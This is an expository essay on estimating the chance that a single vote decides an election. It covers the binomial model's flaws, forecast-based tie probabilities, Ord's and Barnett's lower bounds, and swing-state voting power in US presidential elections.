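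Lucas (2026) reports that a more recent count by Ballotpedia, which includes many local contests, found 660 American elections from 2018 to 2025 with a margin of fewer than ten votes. Of these, 94 had a margin of one vote, and almost a third of those 94 were state legislative races. If recounts or cheating regularly pushed results away from a tie, one-vote wins should be rarer than wins by slightly larger margins. But they make up about a seventh of the total, slightly more than the ninth expected if all nine margins were equally common. This is mild evidence that recounts and cheating don't regularly have this effect, at least in small elections, where there is less to gain from cheating.

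Lucas also cites a database from the Public Interest Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns on election integrity, that lists 1,371 ties and 530 one-vote wins since 1992. One-vote wins should be about twice as common as ties, since either candidate can be the one ahead, so the database probably misses many of them. Ties may be recorded more often because they force officials to do something unusual, which attracts attention. In Ohio, 18 local contests ended in a tie in November 2021, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Power of One Vote*.

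Occasionally one vote decides much more than a local office. In 1985, nearly 2.5 million people voted in the Australian state of Victoria, and control of the state's upper house came down to a tie in one district, Nunawading Province. One more vote for either party would have won that party the seat. Labor won the seat by lot, but a court later ordered a new election, which the Liberals won.

Control of Virginia's House of Delegates also came down to one tied race, in 2017. A recount put the Democrat, Shelly Simonds, one vote ahead of the Republican, David Yancey. A panel of judges then accepted one disputed ballot as a vote for Yancey, which left them with 11,608 votes each. Officials drew Yancey's name from a bowl to break the tie, and the Republicans kept the chamber by 51 seats to 49. Lawyers and judges influenced this result, but if one more Simonds supporter had cast a valid ballot,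 she would have won and the chamber would have split 50–50.

On the official count, Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, so no single ballot was pivotal. To win the state, Gore would have needed 269 of Bush's voters to switch to him, or 538 more of his own supporters to turn out.

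## How likely a tie is in a single electorate

One more vote raises a candidate's chance of winning by about half the chance of a tie, t, so a voter who hopes to influence the result needs to estimate t. The simplest case is a single electorate, such as one state, where everyone votes for Adams or Baker and the candidate with more votes wins. Even in this case, the best-known model's estimate depends heavily on each voter's chance of choosing Adams. In an electorate of 122 million, the model puts the chance of a tie at 1 in 14,000 if each voter has a 50 percent chance of choosing Adams, and at less than 1 in 10<sup>2,659</sup> if each has a 50.5 percent chance.

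### The coin-toss model

The binomial model treats an election as a series of independent coin tosses, one for each voter. Suppose the coin is fair and there are four voters. They can vote in 16 equally likely ways, and six of these give each candidate two votes, so the chance of a tie is 6/16, or 37.5 percent. For any even number of voters, n, the chance is

t = n! / ((n/2)!)² × (1/2)<sup>n</sup>

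where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The fraction counts the ways of choosing which half of the voters support Adams, and (1/2)<sup>n</sup> is the chance of any one way. Owen and Grofman, in *To vote or not to vote*, simplify such expressions with Stirling's formula, which replaces n! with √(2πn) × (n/e)<sup>n</sup>. Most of the terms then cancel, leaving

t ≈ √(2/(πn))

This approximation gives 40 percent for four voters, close to the exact answer, and about 1 in 1,250 for a million voters. Quadrupling the electorate only halves the chance of a tie, so ties would be fairly common even in very large elections.

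The philosopher Jason Brennan used the same model in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011) to argue that voting to change the result is pointless. In his example, 122,293,322 people vote, as in the 2004 presidential election, and the better candidate's victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. Each voter has a 50.5 percent chance of supporting that candidate. Brennan calculated that one more vote for her is worth $4.77 × 10<sup>−2,650</sup>. But Zach Barnett points out in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* that the value is more than a million dollars if each voter's chance is exactly 50 percent.

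The jump occurs because the effect of a small bias compounds over millions of voters. If each voter chooses Adams with chance q, the chance of a tie is the fair-coin figure multiplied by (4q(1 − q))<sup>n/2</sup>. When q is 50.5 percent, 4q(1 − q) is 0.9999, so the bias reduces the chance of a tie by only 0.01 percent for each pair of voters. But Brennan's electorate contains 61 million pairs, so the fair-coin figure is multiplied by about 2 × 10<sup>−2,656</sup>.

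| Each voter's chance of choosing the better candidate | Chance of a tie | Value of one more vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 13,900 | $1.2 million |
| 50.5% | 1.4 × 10<sup>−2,660</sup> | $2.4 × 10<sup>−2,650</sup> |

The last column shows $33 billion multiplied by half the chance of a tie. Brennan used the full chance, so his figure is twice as large, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.

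### Why the model goes wrong

The more independent coin tosses there are, the closer the overall share of heads tends to be to the expected share. In this model the standard deviation of a candidate's share, which measures how far results typically stray from the expected share, is about 50/√n percentage points. For Brennan's electorate that is 0.0045 points. If the expected share is 50 percent, nearly all the probability lies very close to a tie, but at 50.5 percent a tie is 110 standard deviations away. Brennan calculated the chance of a tie using 50.5 percent, so he in effect assumed that his candidate would win by one percentage point.

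Nobody knows the expected share that precisely. In a smaller version of the example, with 500,000 voters, Barnett found that under the model, a candidate with an expected share of 49.5 percent has less than a one in a trillion chance of winning or tying. Real candidates who trail by one point in the polls win quite often.

Mulligan and Hunter applied the model to a typical race for the US House of Representatives, with 100,000 voters and a favourite expected to win 61 percent of the vote. They calculated a chance of less than 1 in 10<sup>1,000</sup> that one vote would decide it. Yet one of the 16,577 House races in their data, the Buffalo contest of 1910, was officially decided by one vote.

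The assumption that voters decide independently is also wrong, because a recession or a scandal moves many of them in the same direction. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption on state results in presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. If voters were independent and evenly divided, percentage margins would be proportional to n<sup>−0.5</sup>, where n is the number of voters, so a state with four times as many voters would typically have a margin half as wide. The best fit to the data was n<sup>−0.16</sup>, which means that margins were only slightly narrower in large states than in small ones.

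To remove the shared influences, they then shifted the results of each election by the same amount in every congressional district, so that the national average was 50 percent, and shuffled the districts at random into imaginary states. The best fit became n<sup>−0.494</sup>, almost exactly what the coin-toss model predicts. The model therefore fails on the real states because voters in the same state, region and country swing together.

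*The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) notes that a biased coin can match the average result, but still predicts far too little variation around that average in a large election.

### From a forecast to the chance of a tie

A better method starts with a forecast that includes the voter's uncertainty about the result. Suppose there are a million other voters, and a forecaster gives Adams an 8 percent chance of getting between 49.5 and 50.5 percent of their votes. That range contains about 10,000 possible vote counts, and one of them is an exact tie. Counts this close together are about equally likely, so the chance of a tie is about 8 percent divided by 10,000, or 1 in 125,000.

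The general formula is

t ≈ f(1/2)/n

Here f is the probability density of Adams's share, and f(1/2) is its value at 50 percent. A density of 1 means that each percentage point of vote share has a 1 percent chance of containing the result, and a density of 8 means an 8 percent chance. The possible shares are 1/n apart, so each has a probability of about f/n. The statisticians I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer (1975) derived this result, as did Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981) in *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote*.

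The same result follows from the coin-toss model if the coin's bias, q, is unknown. Mulligan and Hunter average the binomial chance of a tie over all the values that q might have, weighting each by its density:

t = ∫ n! / ((n/2)!)² × q<sup>n/2</sup>(1 − q)<sup>n/2</sup> f(q) dq

In a large electorate, a tie is practically impossible unless q is extremely close to 50 percent, so only that range contributes to the integral. The density f is nearly constant there and can come outside the integral as f(1/2). The remaining integral is exactly 1/(n + 1), so t ≈ f(1/2)/(n + 1), or about f(1/2)/n for large n.

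The remaining 1/(n + 1) is the probability of a tie when q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. All n + 1 possible counts, from no votes for Adams to n votes, are then equally likely, and one of them is a tie. *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote* (Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui, 2016) shows that uncertainty about q also makes votes correlated. Two voters tossing fair coins both choose Adams a quarter of the time, but if q is equally likely to be anything, they both choose him a third of the time. Allowing for uncertainty about q therefore corrects both of the coin-toss model's mistakes.

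### An example with a normal forecast

Suppose the forecast for Adams's share follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, with mean m and standard deviation s. About two thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the mean. The height of the curve at 50 percent is

f(1/2) = 1/(s√(2π)) × e<sup>−(m − 0.5)²/(2s²)</sup>

If s is 5 percentage points, or 0.05, and the forecast is centred on 50 percent, the exponential term equals 1 and f(1/2) is about 8. With a million other voters, the chance of a tie is then 1 in 125,000, as in the earlier example.

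If the forecast is centred on 60 percent for Adams, a tie is two standard deviations from the mean. The exponential term falls to e<sup>−2</sup>, or 0.135, and f(1/2) falls to 1.08, so the chance of a tie is about 1 in 926,000. Baker now has a 2.3 percent chance of winning, but a tie is only about seven times less likely than in an even race.

| Forecast for Adams | Baker's chance of winning | f(1/2) | Chance of a tie, a million other voters |
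|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 7.98 | 1 in 125,000 |
| 55% | 16% | 4.84 | 1 in 207,000 |
| 60% | 2.3% | 1.08 | 1 in 926,000 |
| 65% | 0.13% | 0.089 | 1 in 11 million |
| 70% | 0.003% | 0.0027 | 1 in 374 million |

As the expected vote share rises from 60 to 70 percent, the chance of a tie falls by a factor of about 400, so in a very lopsided race it is tiny. It is also harder to estimate. Reducing the standard deviation of the forecast from 5 points to 3 raises the chance of a tie in an even race modestly, from 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 75,000, but in a race centred on 60 percent it lowers the chance from 1 in 926,000 to about 1 in 19 million. Forecasters have plenty of experience with the middle of the forecast, which determines the estimate for a close race, but the estimate for a lopsided race depends on how often forecasts are badly wrong, which is much harder to judge.

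This kind of forecast gives a very different result for Brennan's example. If his candidate is expected to win 50.5 percent of the vote, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance of a tie among 122 million voters is about 1 in 15 million, and one more vote for her is worth about $1,070. Lowering her expected share to 50 percent raises the value of a vote by only half a percent. Like Brennan's original, this calculation treats the country as one electorate, but presidential elections have two stages.

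A voter without a forecast can infer the chance of a tie from past election results, an approach that *Three Stories about the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote* (Usher, 2011) calls the "common sense model". For state legislative races, Mulligan and Hunter estimated that f(1/2) is about 2, so a typical contested race with 20,000 voters has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tie. The value of 2 is an average over safe and competitive seats, so it is lower than the figure of 8 for an even race. They also found that the frequency of one-vote results is roughly inversely proportional to the number of votes cast, as the formula predicts.

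### Ord's lower bound

Estimating f(1/2) requires a fairly detailed forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord found a way to set a minimum for t using only the number of other voters and the underdog's chance of winning. Andrew Gelman presented this method on his blog in *A new argument for estimating the probability*. Ord assumes that the forecast has a single peak, so results never become more likely as they get further from it.

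Let n be the number of other voters, again even, and let u be the underdog's chance of winning. The proof has four steps.

1. Line up the possible results, from no votes for Adams to n votes for Adams, with the tie in the middle. There are n/2 results on each side of the tie. Since the forecast has only one peak, at least one side does not contain it.
2. On a side without the peak, results become more likely, or at least no less likely, as they approach the tie. The tie is therefore at least as likely as any single result on that side.
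3. The side has n/2 results, each with a probability of at most t. Their total probability is therefore at most t × n/2.
4. Those are all the results in which one particular candidate wins. If that candidate is the underdog, their total probability is u, and if it is the favourite, their total probability is at least u. Either way, t × n/2 is at least u, so

t ≥ 2u/n

In an electorate of n voters, the chance of a tie is at least 1/n if the candidates are equally likely to win, 1/(5n) if the underdog has a 10 percent chance, and 1/(50n) if the underdog has a 1 percent chance. A person who gives the underdog a 10 percent chance in an electorate of a million therefore can't consistently believe that the chance of a tie is less than 1 in 5 million, unless they think the forecast has more than one peak.

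The true chance is usually well above this minimum. It would equal the minimum, 2u/n, only if every result on one side were equally likely, so that a candidate was as likely to win every vote as to win narrowly. With the normal forecast centred on 60 percent, Ord's minimum is 1 in 22 million and the true chance is 1 in 926,000.

The bound also applies to the coin-toss model, because it has a single peak. Rearranged, the inequality gives u ≤ t × n/2, so anyone who accepts Brennan's chance of a tie must also accept that an underdog expected to get 49.5 percent of the vote has a chance of winning of less than 9 × 10<sup>−2,653</sup>. Barnett, who obtained the same figure by similar reasoning, compares it to a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row.

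Some readers of Gelman's post thought Ord was claiming that the chance of a tie can never be below 1/n, and one called the idea of proving this "ludicrous". Gelman agreed that 1/n is not a minimum in California. He expected 15 to 20 million people to vote there and thought the chance of a tie was much lower than 1 in 20 million. Another reader pointed out that Ord's minimum is 1/n only when the candidates have equal chances. If the underdog in California had a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning and 16 million people voted, the minimum would be 1 in 80 billion. The bound is therefore useful in a competitive race but hardly constrains the chance of a tie in a safe state.

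### Barnett's stronger bound

Barnett developed a similar argument independently and reached a higher minimum by assuming a little more. He wanted to show that the chance of casting a decisive vote is often at least 1/N, where N is the number of citizens, including the voter. Combined with a condition about the stakes, this would make voting worthwhile for someone who cares about everyone affected. He needs three assumptions:

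- **Partial unimodality:** the favourite is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as any particular smaller share.
- **Narrow upsets:** if the favourite fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that she finishes within ten percentage points of her opponent.
- **A competitive race:** the underdog has at least a 10 percent chance of winning.

Suppose there are a million other citizens and all of them vote. The favourite fails to win a majority at least 10 percent of the time. In at least half of those cases she is within ten points of her opponent, so she has between 45 and 50 percent of the vote. The chance of a result in that range is at least 5 percent. The range contains 50,000 possible counts, and a tie is at least as likely as any other. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 5 percent divided by 50,000, or 1 in a million.

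The same reasoning for other values of u gives t ≥ 10u/N, five times Ord's minimum. The chance of a tie is at least 5/N in an even race and at least 3/N when the underdog has a 30 percent chance of winning. The minimum is higher than Ord's because the assumption of narrow upsets puts at least half of the underdog's chance of winning in a tenth of the range that Ord's proof allows.

Recent elections support the assumption that upsets are narrow. Barnett found twelve US Senate races from 2010 to 2018 in which the leader in the polling average lost. In all but one, Kansas in 2014, that candidate came within ten points of winning. In Brennan's example, a chance of 1/N makes one more vote for the better candidate worth at least $134.92.

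### Forecasts with two peaks

In *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, Liron and Enoch (2023) accept narrow upsets but doubt partial unimodality. They describe cases where the favourite expects 52 percent of the vote but is more likely to get 48 percent than to tie.

In one case Liron and Enoch imagine, pollsters have trouble reaching part of the population. The favourite will get about 52 percent if they have corrected for this and about 48 percent if they haven't. In another, the polls are accurate, but a terrorist attack just before the election might move 4 percent of voters to her more hawkish opponent. She gets about 52 percent without an attack and about 48 percent with one, so a tie is unlikely either way. In a third, a guru whose followers make up 4 percent of the electorate might tell them to switch sides.

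These cases are possible, but how much they reduce the chance of a tie depends on how accurate the forecast would be if the voter knew which situation she was in. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the result will be centred on 52 percent and a 30 percent chance that it will be centred on 48 percent, with normal errors around each centre. The next table shows the chance of a tie with a million other voters.

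| Standard deviation around each centre | Density at 48% | Density at 50% | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 23.9 | 0.027 | 1 in 37 million |
| 1 point | 12.0 | 5.4 | 1 in 185,000 |
| 2 points | 7.9 | 12.1 | 1 in 83,000 |

With a standard deviation of half a point, Liron and Enoch are right, and the chance of a tie is far below 1/n. With a standard deviation of one point, 48 percent is still more likely than 50 percent, so partial unimodality fails, but the chance of a tie is more than five times 1/n. With a standard deviation of two points, the dip between the peaks disappears. In this example, the chance of a tie falls below 1/n only when the standard deviation is less than about 0.7 points.

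Forecasts are rarely that accurate. Gelman and colleagues report that a model predicting state results in presidential elections two months ahead was typically off by about 3.5 points. Some of that error presumably came from polling mistakes and late events like those in Liron and Enoch's cases. The error left after accounting for them would be smaller, but it would have to be much smaller to leave a deep gap at 50 percent.

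Liron and Enoch give two examples from 2016: polls included too few white voters without college degrees, and there was a late swing to Trump. These show that large shared errors happen, but a shared error gives the forecast two peaks only if it is likely to be either absent or close to one particular size. If the error could be one point, two points or five, it only widens the forecast.

They also cite Nate Silver's forecast for the Senate in 2014, in which Republicans were most likely to win 52 seats but more likely to win 49 or 50 than 51. That forecast of seats has two peaks, but this doesn't imply that a forecast of any state's vote share would have two peaks.

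Finally, they cite Mulligan and Hunter's study of close elections, which found fewer extremely narrow results than expected. The shortage was in margins under 25 votes in House races, and mainly in margins under five votes in state legislative races. In a House race with 100,000 voters, 25 votes is 0.025% of the vote. A polling mistake or a terrorist attack could not produce a shortage confined to such small margins, and recounts are a more plausible explanation.

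Liron and Enoch report two replies that Barnett made in correspondence. One is that a possible shift can also make a tie more likely. If the favourite leads by 52 percent to 48 and the possible mistake would cut her share by two points, the extra peak is at 50 percent, which is a tie. Liron and Enoch answer that some shifts happen only in close races. For example, a minority group that seldom votes might turn out in large numbers because polls show that its candidate could win, and raise his share well above 50 percent. If he were far behind, the group's members would not have this reason to vote.

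Barnett's other reply is that voters rarely know where the peaks are. In the 70–30 example with a standard deviation of half a point, the chance of a tie was 1 in 37 million for a voter who knew that an attack would lower the favourite's expected share by exactly four points. If an attack could instead lower it by anything from zero to eight points, with every amount equally likely, her expected share after an attack could be anywhere from 44 to 52 percent. A voter who averages over all these possibilities gets a density of about 3.8 at 50 percent, and a chance of a tie of about 1 in 265,000.

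Liron and Enoch are not sure that averaging is legitimate, because uncertainty about where the peaks lie is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. But a voter needs a single probability of a tie to weigh the expected benefit of voting against the time and effort it takes. She gets it by averaging the chance of a tie across the possible situations, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The density f in t ≈ f(1/2)/n is meant to include all of her uncertainty, whatever its source.

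Ord's bound still applies within each situation. A voter might think that either Adams or Baker has a 95 percent chance of winning, but not know which. If each of the two possible forecasts has a single peak, the chance of a tie is at least 1/(10n) under both, and therefore overall.

Liron and Enoch's stronger point is that some voters know a lot about their own election. If a voter knew that the guru controlled exactly 4 percent of the vote and that the polls were otherwise accurate to within half a percentage point, they would have good reason to think a tie very unlikely.

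## Why one vote counts for more in a swing state

If all votes in an election are counted together, one vote can decide the result when the others are tied. In an American presidential election, breaking a tie in one state decides the presidency only if the Electoral College is close enough for that state's electors to change the outcome. The chance that one vote decides the presidency is the probability of a tie in the voter's state multiplied by the probability that, given a tie, the state's electors are decisive. That chance can be a thousand times larger in one state than in another.

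### The two-part formula

In their study of the 2008 election, Gelman and colleagues split the chance of a decisive tie into two parts:

t = Pr(the state is necessary) × Pr(the state is tied, given that it is necessary)

A state is necessary if neither candidate has won without it. Pennsylvania has 19 electors, which leaves 519 elsewhere. If the other states split 265–254, whoever carries Pennsylvania becomes president. If they split 275–244, the leader has already won. If they split 269–250, winning Pennsylvania would only bring the trailing candidate to a 269–269 tie, so Gelman and colleagues count that case as half. The gain from one added vote, p, is again about half of t.

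A tipping-point state is not always necessary in this sense. Pennsylvania was the tipping-point state in 2024, but Trump would still have had 293 electors without it. He could have lost any single state, even Texas with its 40 electors, and still won. Given the other states' results, no single ballot could have changed the president that year, even in a state with an exact tie. In 2000, Bush won with 271 electors, so every state he carried was necessary, although only Florida came close to a tie.

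The probability p is about the same for supporters of the favourite and of the underdog, because a one-vote lead is about as likely for either candidate. A Republican and a Democrat in California therefore have about the same small chance of changing the result, even if the Republican feels that voting is hopeless and the Democrat feels that it is unnecessary.

### What a tie in California would mean

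Gelman argued in The Monkey Cage (2016), a political science blog, that if a safe state is tied, the national election is so lopsided that the state's electors don't matter. Harris, for example, won California by about 20 points in 2024. For the state to tie, a tenth of its voters would have to switch from the Democrats to the Republicans, and whatever caused that would almost certainly move voters elsewhere. A similar shift across the country would give the Republicans New York and Illinois too, and they would win the presidency easily without California.

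In their 1998 paper, Gelman and colleagues take the probabilities in the other order, which makes this easier to see. They multiply the chance that a state is tied by the chance that its electors are necessary if it is tied. To find the second number, they add a tie in the state to their data as if it had already happened, refit the forecast and simulate the other 49 states. A tie in Utah makes the refitted forecast much more Democratic everywhere, so Utah's electors are hardly ever necessary.

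Both orders give the same answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two states each have 7 million voters and the same number of electors. The Democrat's expected national share is 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Each state follows the national swing, plus its own error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose a state is necessary whenever the Democrat's national share is between 49 and 51 percent.

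| | Swing state, 50% Democratic expected | Safe state, 58% Democratic expected |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a tie | 1 in 562,000 | 1 in 12.7 million |
| Chance that a tied state is necessary | 48% | 0.6% |
| Chance that the state is necessary | 31% | 31% |
| Chance of a tie if it is necessary | 1 in 365,000 | 1 in 617 million |
| Chance of a decisive tie, t | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 2 billion |
| Gain from one added vote, p | 1 in 2.4 million | 1 in 4 billion |

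The first two rows multiply to t, and so do the next two. A tie is 23 times less likely in the safe state than in the swing state. If the safe state ties, the Democrat's national share is probably about 45 percent, so the state is 74 times less likely to be necessary than a tied swing state. These two differences together make a decisive tie about 1,700 times less likely in the safe state.

In the 2008 calculation, voters in a safe state are at a disadvantage only because their state is unlikely to tie when its electors are necessary. California had 55 electors, so Gelman and colleagues estimated an 18 percent chance that they would be necessary, but only a 1 in 100 million chance of a tie there if they were. New Hampshire's 4 electors had less than a 1 percent chance of being necessary, but a 1 in 70,000 chance of a tie if they were. A vote in New Hampshire was therefore far more likely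 to matter.

A state can be competitive and still have little influence on who wins the presidency. In October 2020, Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman examined The Economist's forecast for that year's election in *How to think about extremely unlikely events*. Biden won Ohio in 13,789 of the forecast's 40,000 simulations, about a third, and he won the presidency in all of those. When he did well enough to carry Ohio, he also won enough other states to become president without it.

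### Estimates from 1992 to 2016

The 1998 paper estimated the chance of a decisive tie in 1992 at about 1 in 10 million for most states. The chance was 1 in 3.5 million in Vermont, which was then near the national median, and about a tenth as high in Utah. These figures count a tie in full, so p was half as large. In the landslides of 1964, 1972 and 1984, the chance was roughly 1 in hundreds of millions in every state. When the national result is lopsided, a close race within one state adds little to the chance that a vote there is decisive.

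For 2008, Gelman, Silver and Edlin used 10,000 simulations that Silver had produced from opinion polls in late October. The simulations allowed for a national swing and separate errors in each state. For each state, the researchers counted how often its electors were necessary, then used the spread of the state's results in those simulations to estimate the chance of a tie.

They found that a vote was most likely to matter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million. The average across all American voters was 1 in 60 million. In New York, California and Texas, the chance was closer to 1 in a billion. Ballot Access News' *Statisticians Say New Mexico Voters Have Most Power in Presidential Election* gives more detailed figures of 1 in 6.1 million in New Mexico, less than 1 in 100 million in 34 states, and 1 in 490 billion in the District of Columbia.

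The 2008 study's figures already give p, the gain from one added vote, so they should not be halved, even though the study describes its second factor as the chance of an exact tie. The calculation uses the probability of each one-vote step in the margin, which averages over odd and even numbers of voters, and a tie is impossible when the number is odd. The study's example for campaigns confirms this. Turning out 1,000 more supporters in New Mexico would have had a 1 in 6,000 chance of swinging the election, or 1 in 6 million for each supporter. The average p in 2008 was therefore about 1 in 60 million, rather than 1 in 120 million.

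For 2016, Pierre-Antoine Kremp combined his open-source forecast with Gelman's 2008 method to estimate the chance that one vote would decide the election. He estimated 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado, 1 in 2 million in Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, 1 in 3 million in Michigan, New Mexico, North Carolina and Florida, and 1 in 5 million in Maine. Maryland, Vermont, Idaho, Wyoming and Oklahoma had some of the lowest chances. In The Monkey Cage, Gelman put the chance below 1 in a billion in New York, California, Kansas and Alabama.

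In the states where a single vote mattered most, it had a higher chance of deciding the election in 2016 than in 2008, mainly because the national race looked closer. Obama had a comfortable lead in late October 2008, and there was only a 1.2 percent chance that New Mexico's electors would be necessary to win the Electoral College.

### Pennsylvania in 2024

Silver's forecast for 2024 gives a more direct way to calculate, without the two factors, how much a candidate's chance of becoming president would rise with extra votes in one state. In the summer of 2024, Silver wanted to know how much Kamala Harris would gain by choosing Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, as her running mate. He took 40,000 simulated elections, of which Harris won 19,081 (47.7 percent), then improved her result in Pennsylvania and left every other state unchanged.

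An extra half point in her Pennsylvania margin won her another 401 simulations. An extra full point raised her chance of becoming president to 49.6 percent, a gain of about two percentage points. One point of the margin in Pennsylvania is about 68,000 votes. If 68,000 votes raise her chance by 2 percent, each one raises it by

0.02 / 68,000 ≈ 1 in 3.4 million

This is p for someone choosing between voting for Harris and staying at home. Switching a voter from Trump to Harris would have had twice the chance of changing the result, about 1 in 1.7 million.

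The 2 percent comes from the two-part formula. At the end of August, Silver's forecast for Trump's margin in Pennsylvania was centred on 0.6 points with a standard deviation of 5.3, so Trump had about a 7.5 percent chance of winning the state by less than one point. The extra votes would matter only if he also needed Pennsylvania to win the presidency. Overall, the chance that he would win with Pennsylvania but lose without it was about 9 percent. If Pennsylvania was close, that chance rose to between 25 and 30 percent, because a close result there usually comes with a close national election. Multiplying 7.5 percent by 25 to 30 percent gives about 2 percent. Using the 9 percent figure instead would underestimate p by a factor of three.

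Silver also published a voter power index, which compares a vote in each state with the average American vote. Pennsylvania scored 8.2 and Wisconsin 4.8. This implies that the chance of one vote deciding the election was about 1 in 5.8 million in Wisconsin and 1 in 28 million for the average voter. The population-weighted average across the seven swing states was about 1 in 6 million.

These values depend on how uncertain the forecast was. Its standard deviation of 5.3 points allowed for polling errors and two more months of campaigning. Voters in a polarised country may change their minds less than they used to, which would make a result near the centre of the forecast more likely and raise p, perhaps by a fifth.

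By the last week of the campaign the race was still even, and some estimates of the chance that one vote in Pennsylvania would decide the election had risen to about 1 in a million. One of them, 1 in 874,000, assumed that the forecasts of the two candidates' vote totals would typically be off by 80,000 and 90,000 votes, independently. That makes the typical error in the margin about 120,000 votes, or 1.7 points. The estimate also assumed a 35 percent chance that, if Pennsylvania tied, its electoral votes would decide the election.

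Assuming an error of 1.7 points is optimistic. Morris (2024), in *538's final forecasts for the 2024 election*, expected polls to miss by 3.8 points on average. With errors of that size, 7 million voters and the same 35 percent, p is about 1 in 2.4 million. The final polling average in Pennsylvania had Harris ahead by 0.2 points and Trump won by 1.7, so the polls missed by 1.9 points. One miss of that size is compatible with either assumption.

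| Election | Highest p | Average p | Lowest p reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Vermont, 1 in 7 million | about 1 in 20 million | Utah, about 1 in 70 million |
| 2008 | New Mexico, 1 in 6.1 million | 1 in 60 million | D.C., 1 in 490 billion |
| 2016 | New Hampshire and Colorado, 1 in 1 million | – | New York, California, Kansas and Alabama, under 1 in 1 billion |
| 2024, summer forecast | Pennsylvania, 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 28 million | – |

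The rows come from different forecasts, made at different lengths of time before the election, so they are a poor guide to trends. Comparable figures for 2028 will require a joint forecast for all the states, and without nominees, any such forecast still has a very wide range of outcomes.

### "Decided by fewer than 100,000 votes"

Campaigners often point out that a few tens of thousands of votes decided recent elections. In 2020, Trump would have tied the Electoral College with 10,457 more votes in Arizona, 11,779 more in Georgia and 20,682 more in Wisconsin, a total of 42,918. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president. In 2016, the corresponding figure for Clinton was 77,744. Even in Pennsylvania in 2024, however, a single vote had less than a 1 in 3 million chance of deciding the election, far below the 1 in 100,000 that these totals might suggest for a swing state.

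Three of the six presidential elections from 2000 to 2020 were decided by less than one point in the tipping-point state, but this may be partly luck. If the margin in that state has a standard deviation of 4 points, at least three of six elections will be that close about a tenth of the time. It is therefore a mistake to assume that the next election will be as close. Silver's forecast gave about a 20 percent chance that fewer than 100,000 votes would decide the 2024 election.

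A larger part of the mistake is overlooking that the 42,918 votes had to be in three particular states, in the right proportions. Another 50,000 Trump votes in Wisconsin alone would not have changed the winner, because Biden would still have had 296 electors.

Nobody knows beforehand which states will decide an election. Someone who learned in August 2016 that the election would be this close, and then consulted FiveThirtyEight's voter power index, would have gone to New Mexico, Nevada and New Hampshire, but the deciding votes were in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. In August 2020 the obvious choice was Pennsylvania, which Biden won by a larger margin than Arizona, Georgia or Wisconsin. Margins are measured after an election in the states that turned out to matter, so a voter estimating the chance of casting a decisive vote beforehand has to spread that probability over every state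 that might decide the result.

### How surely a state is safe

People usually cite the Democrats' losses in 2016 as evidence that nobody should trust a state forecast. According to Lambert (2020), in *Trump shocked the world four years ago in Wisconsin*, FiveThirtyEight's forecast had given Clinton a 77 percent chance in Pennsylvania, 78.9 percent in Michigan and 83.5 percent in Wisconsin, but she lost all three states.

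If the three results had been independent, the chance of losing them all would have been 0.8 percent. But polling errors are usually similar in similar states, so one loss made the others much more likely, and the same forecast gave Trump a chance of more than one in four of winning the presidency. These states were also not safe in the sense used here. A candidate with a 17 percent chance of winning has a realistic chance, and Kremp calculated that a vote in Wisconsin or Pennsylvania had a 1 in 2 million chance of being decisive, among the highest in the country. A voter in Milwaukee who relied on that probability, rather than on the widespread belief that Wisconsin was Democratic, would have had good reason to take the race seriously.

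States also change category between elections. None of the four states where a vote counted most in 2008 was among the seven swing states of 2024. Ohio and Florida were in the second tier in 2008, and by 2024 Morris was calling Ohio "reliably red". Vermont went from one of the most influential states in 1992 to one of the least in 2016. Relying on a state's reputation is therefore risky, but these changes took years and were visible in the polls, so they are less of a problem for a forecast made in the last week of a campaign.

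Nebraska and Maine need separate treatment because they give some electors to the winners of congressional districts. Gelman, Silver and Edlin ignored this in 2008, and admitted the mistake after Obama won an elector from a Nebraska district. In 2020, Omaha voters lived in a competitive district within a very safe state. That October, FiveThirtyEight's simulations gave Biden a 78 percent chance of winning Nebraska's second district, which includes Omaha, but a 1 percent chance of winning the state as a whole.

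### Chances near one in a billion

As in a single electorate, an estimate for a very lopsided state depends on the forecast's tails, meaning the probabilities it gives to results very far from the expected one. The 2008 study shows how much this matters by calculating some of the chances twice, once with a normal distribution and once with a Student-t distribution, whose wider tails make large surprises more likely.

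| | Normal distribution | Wider tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 1 in 29 million | 1 in 32 million |
| Utah | 1 in 1.1 quadrillion | 1 in 5 billion |
| District of Columbia | 5 × 10<sup>−85</sup> | 1 in 500 billion |

Ohio's chance hardly changes, while Utah's rises by a factor of about 200,000 and the District of Columbia's by more than 70 orders of magnitude. Even without wide tails, small changes in the assumptions have large effects. In the invented example above, raising each state's own error from 2 points to 3 lowers t in the swing state from 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 1.7 million, but raises it in the safe state from 1 in 2 billion to 1 in 53 million.

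Little data exists to settle the question. Statisticians can work from past near misses in a close state, but Morris and colleagues could find no comparable ones for an event such as Trump winning California. Their forecast gave him 33 percent of the vote there, so they could reasonably estimate the chance that he would get 35 percent, but they thought any model that took him from 35 to 50 percent was "completely speculative". They concluded that such probabilities are essentially impossible to quantify with any precision.

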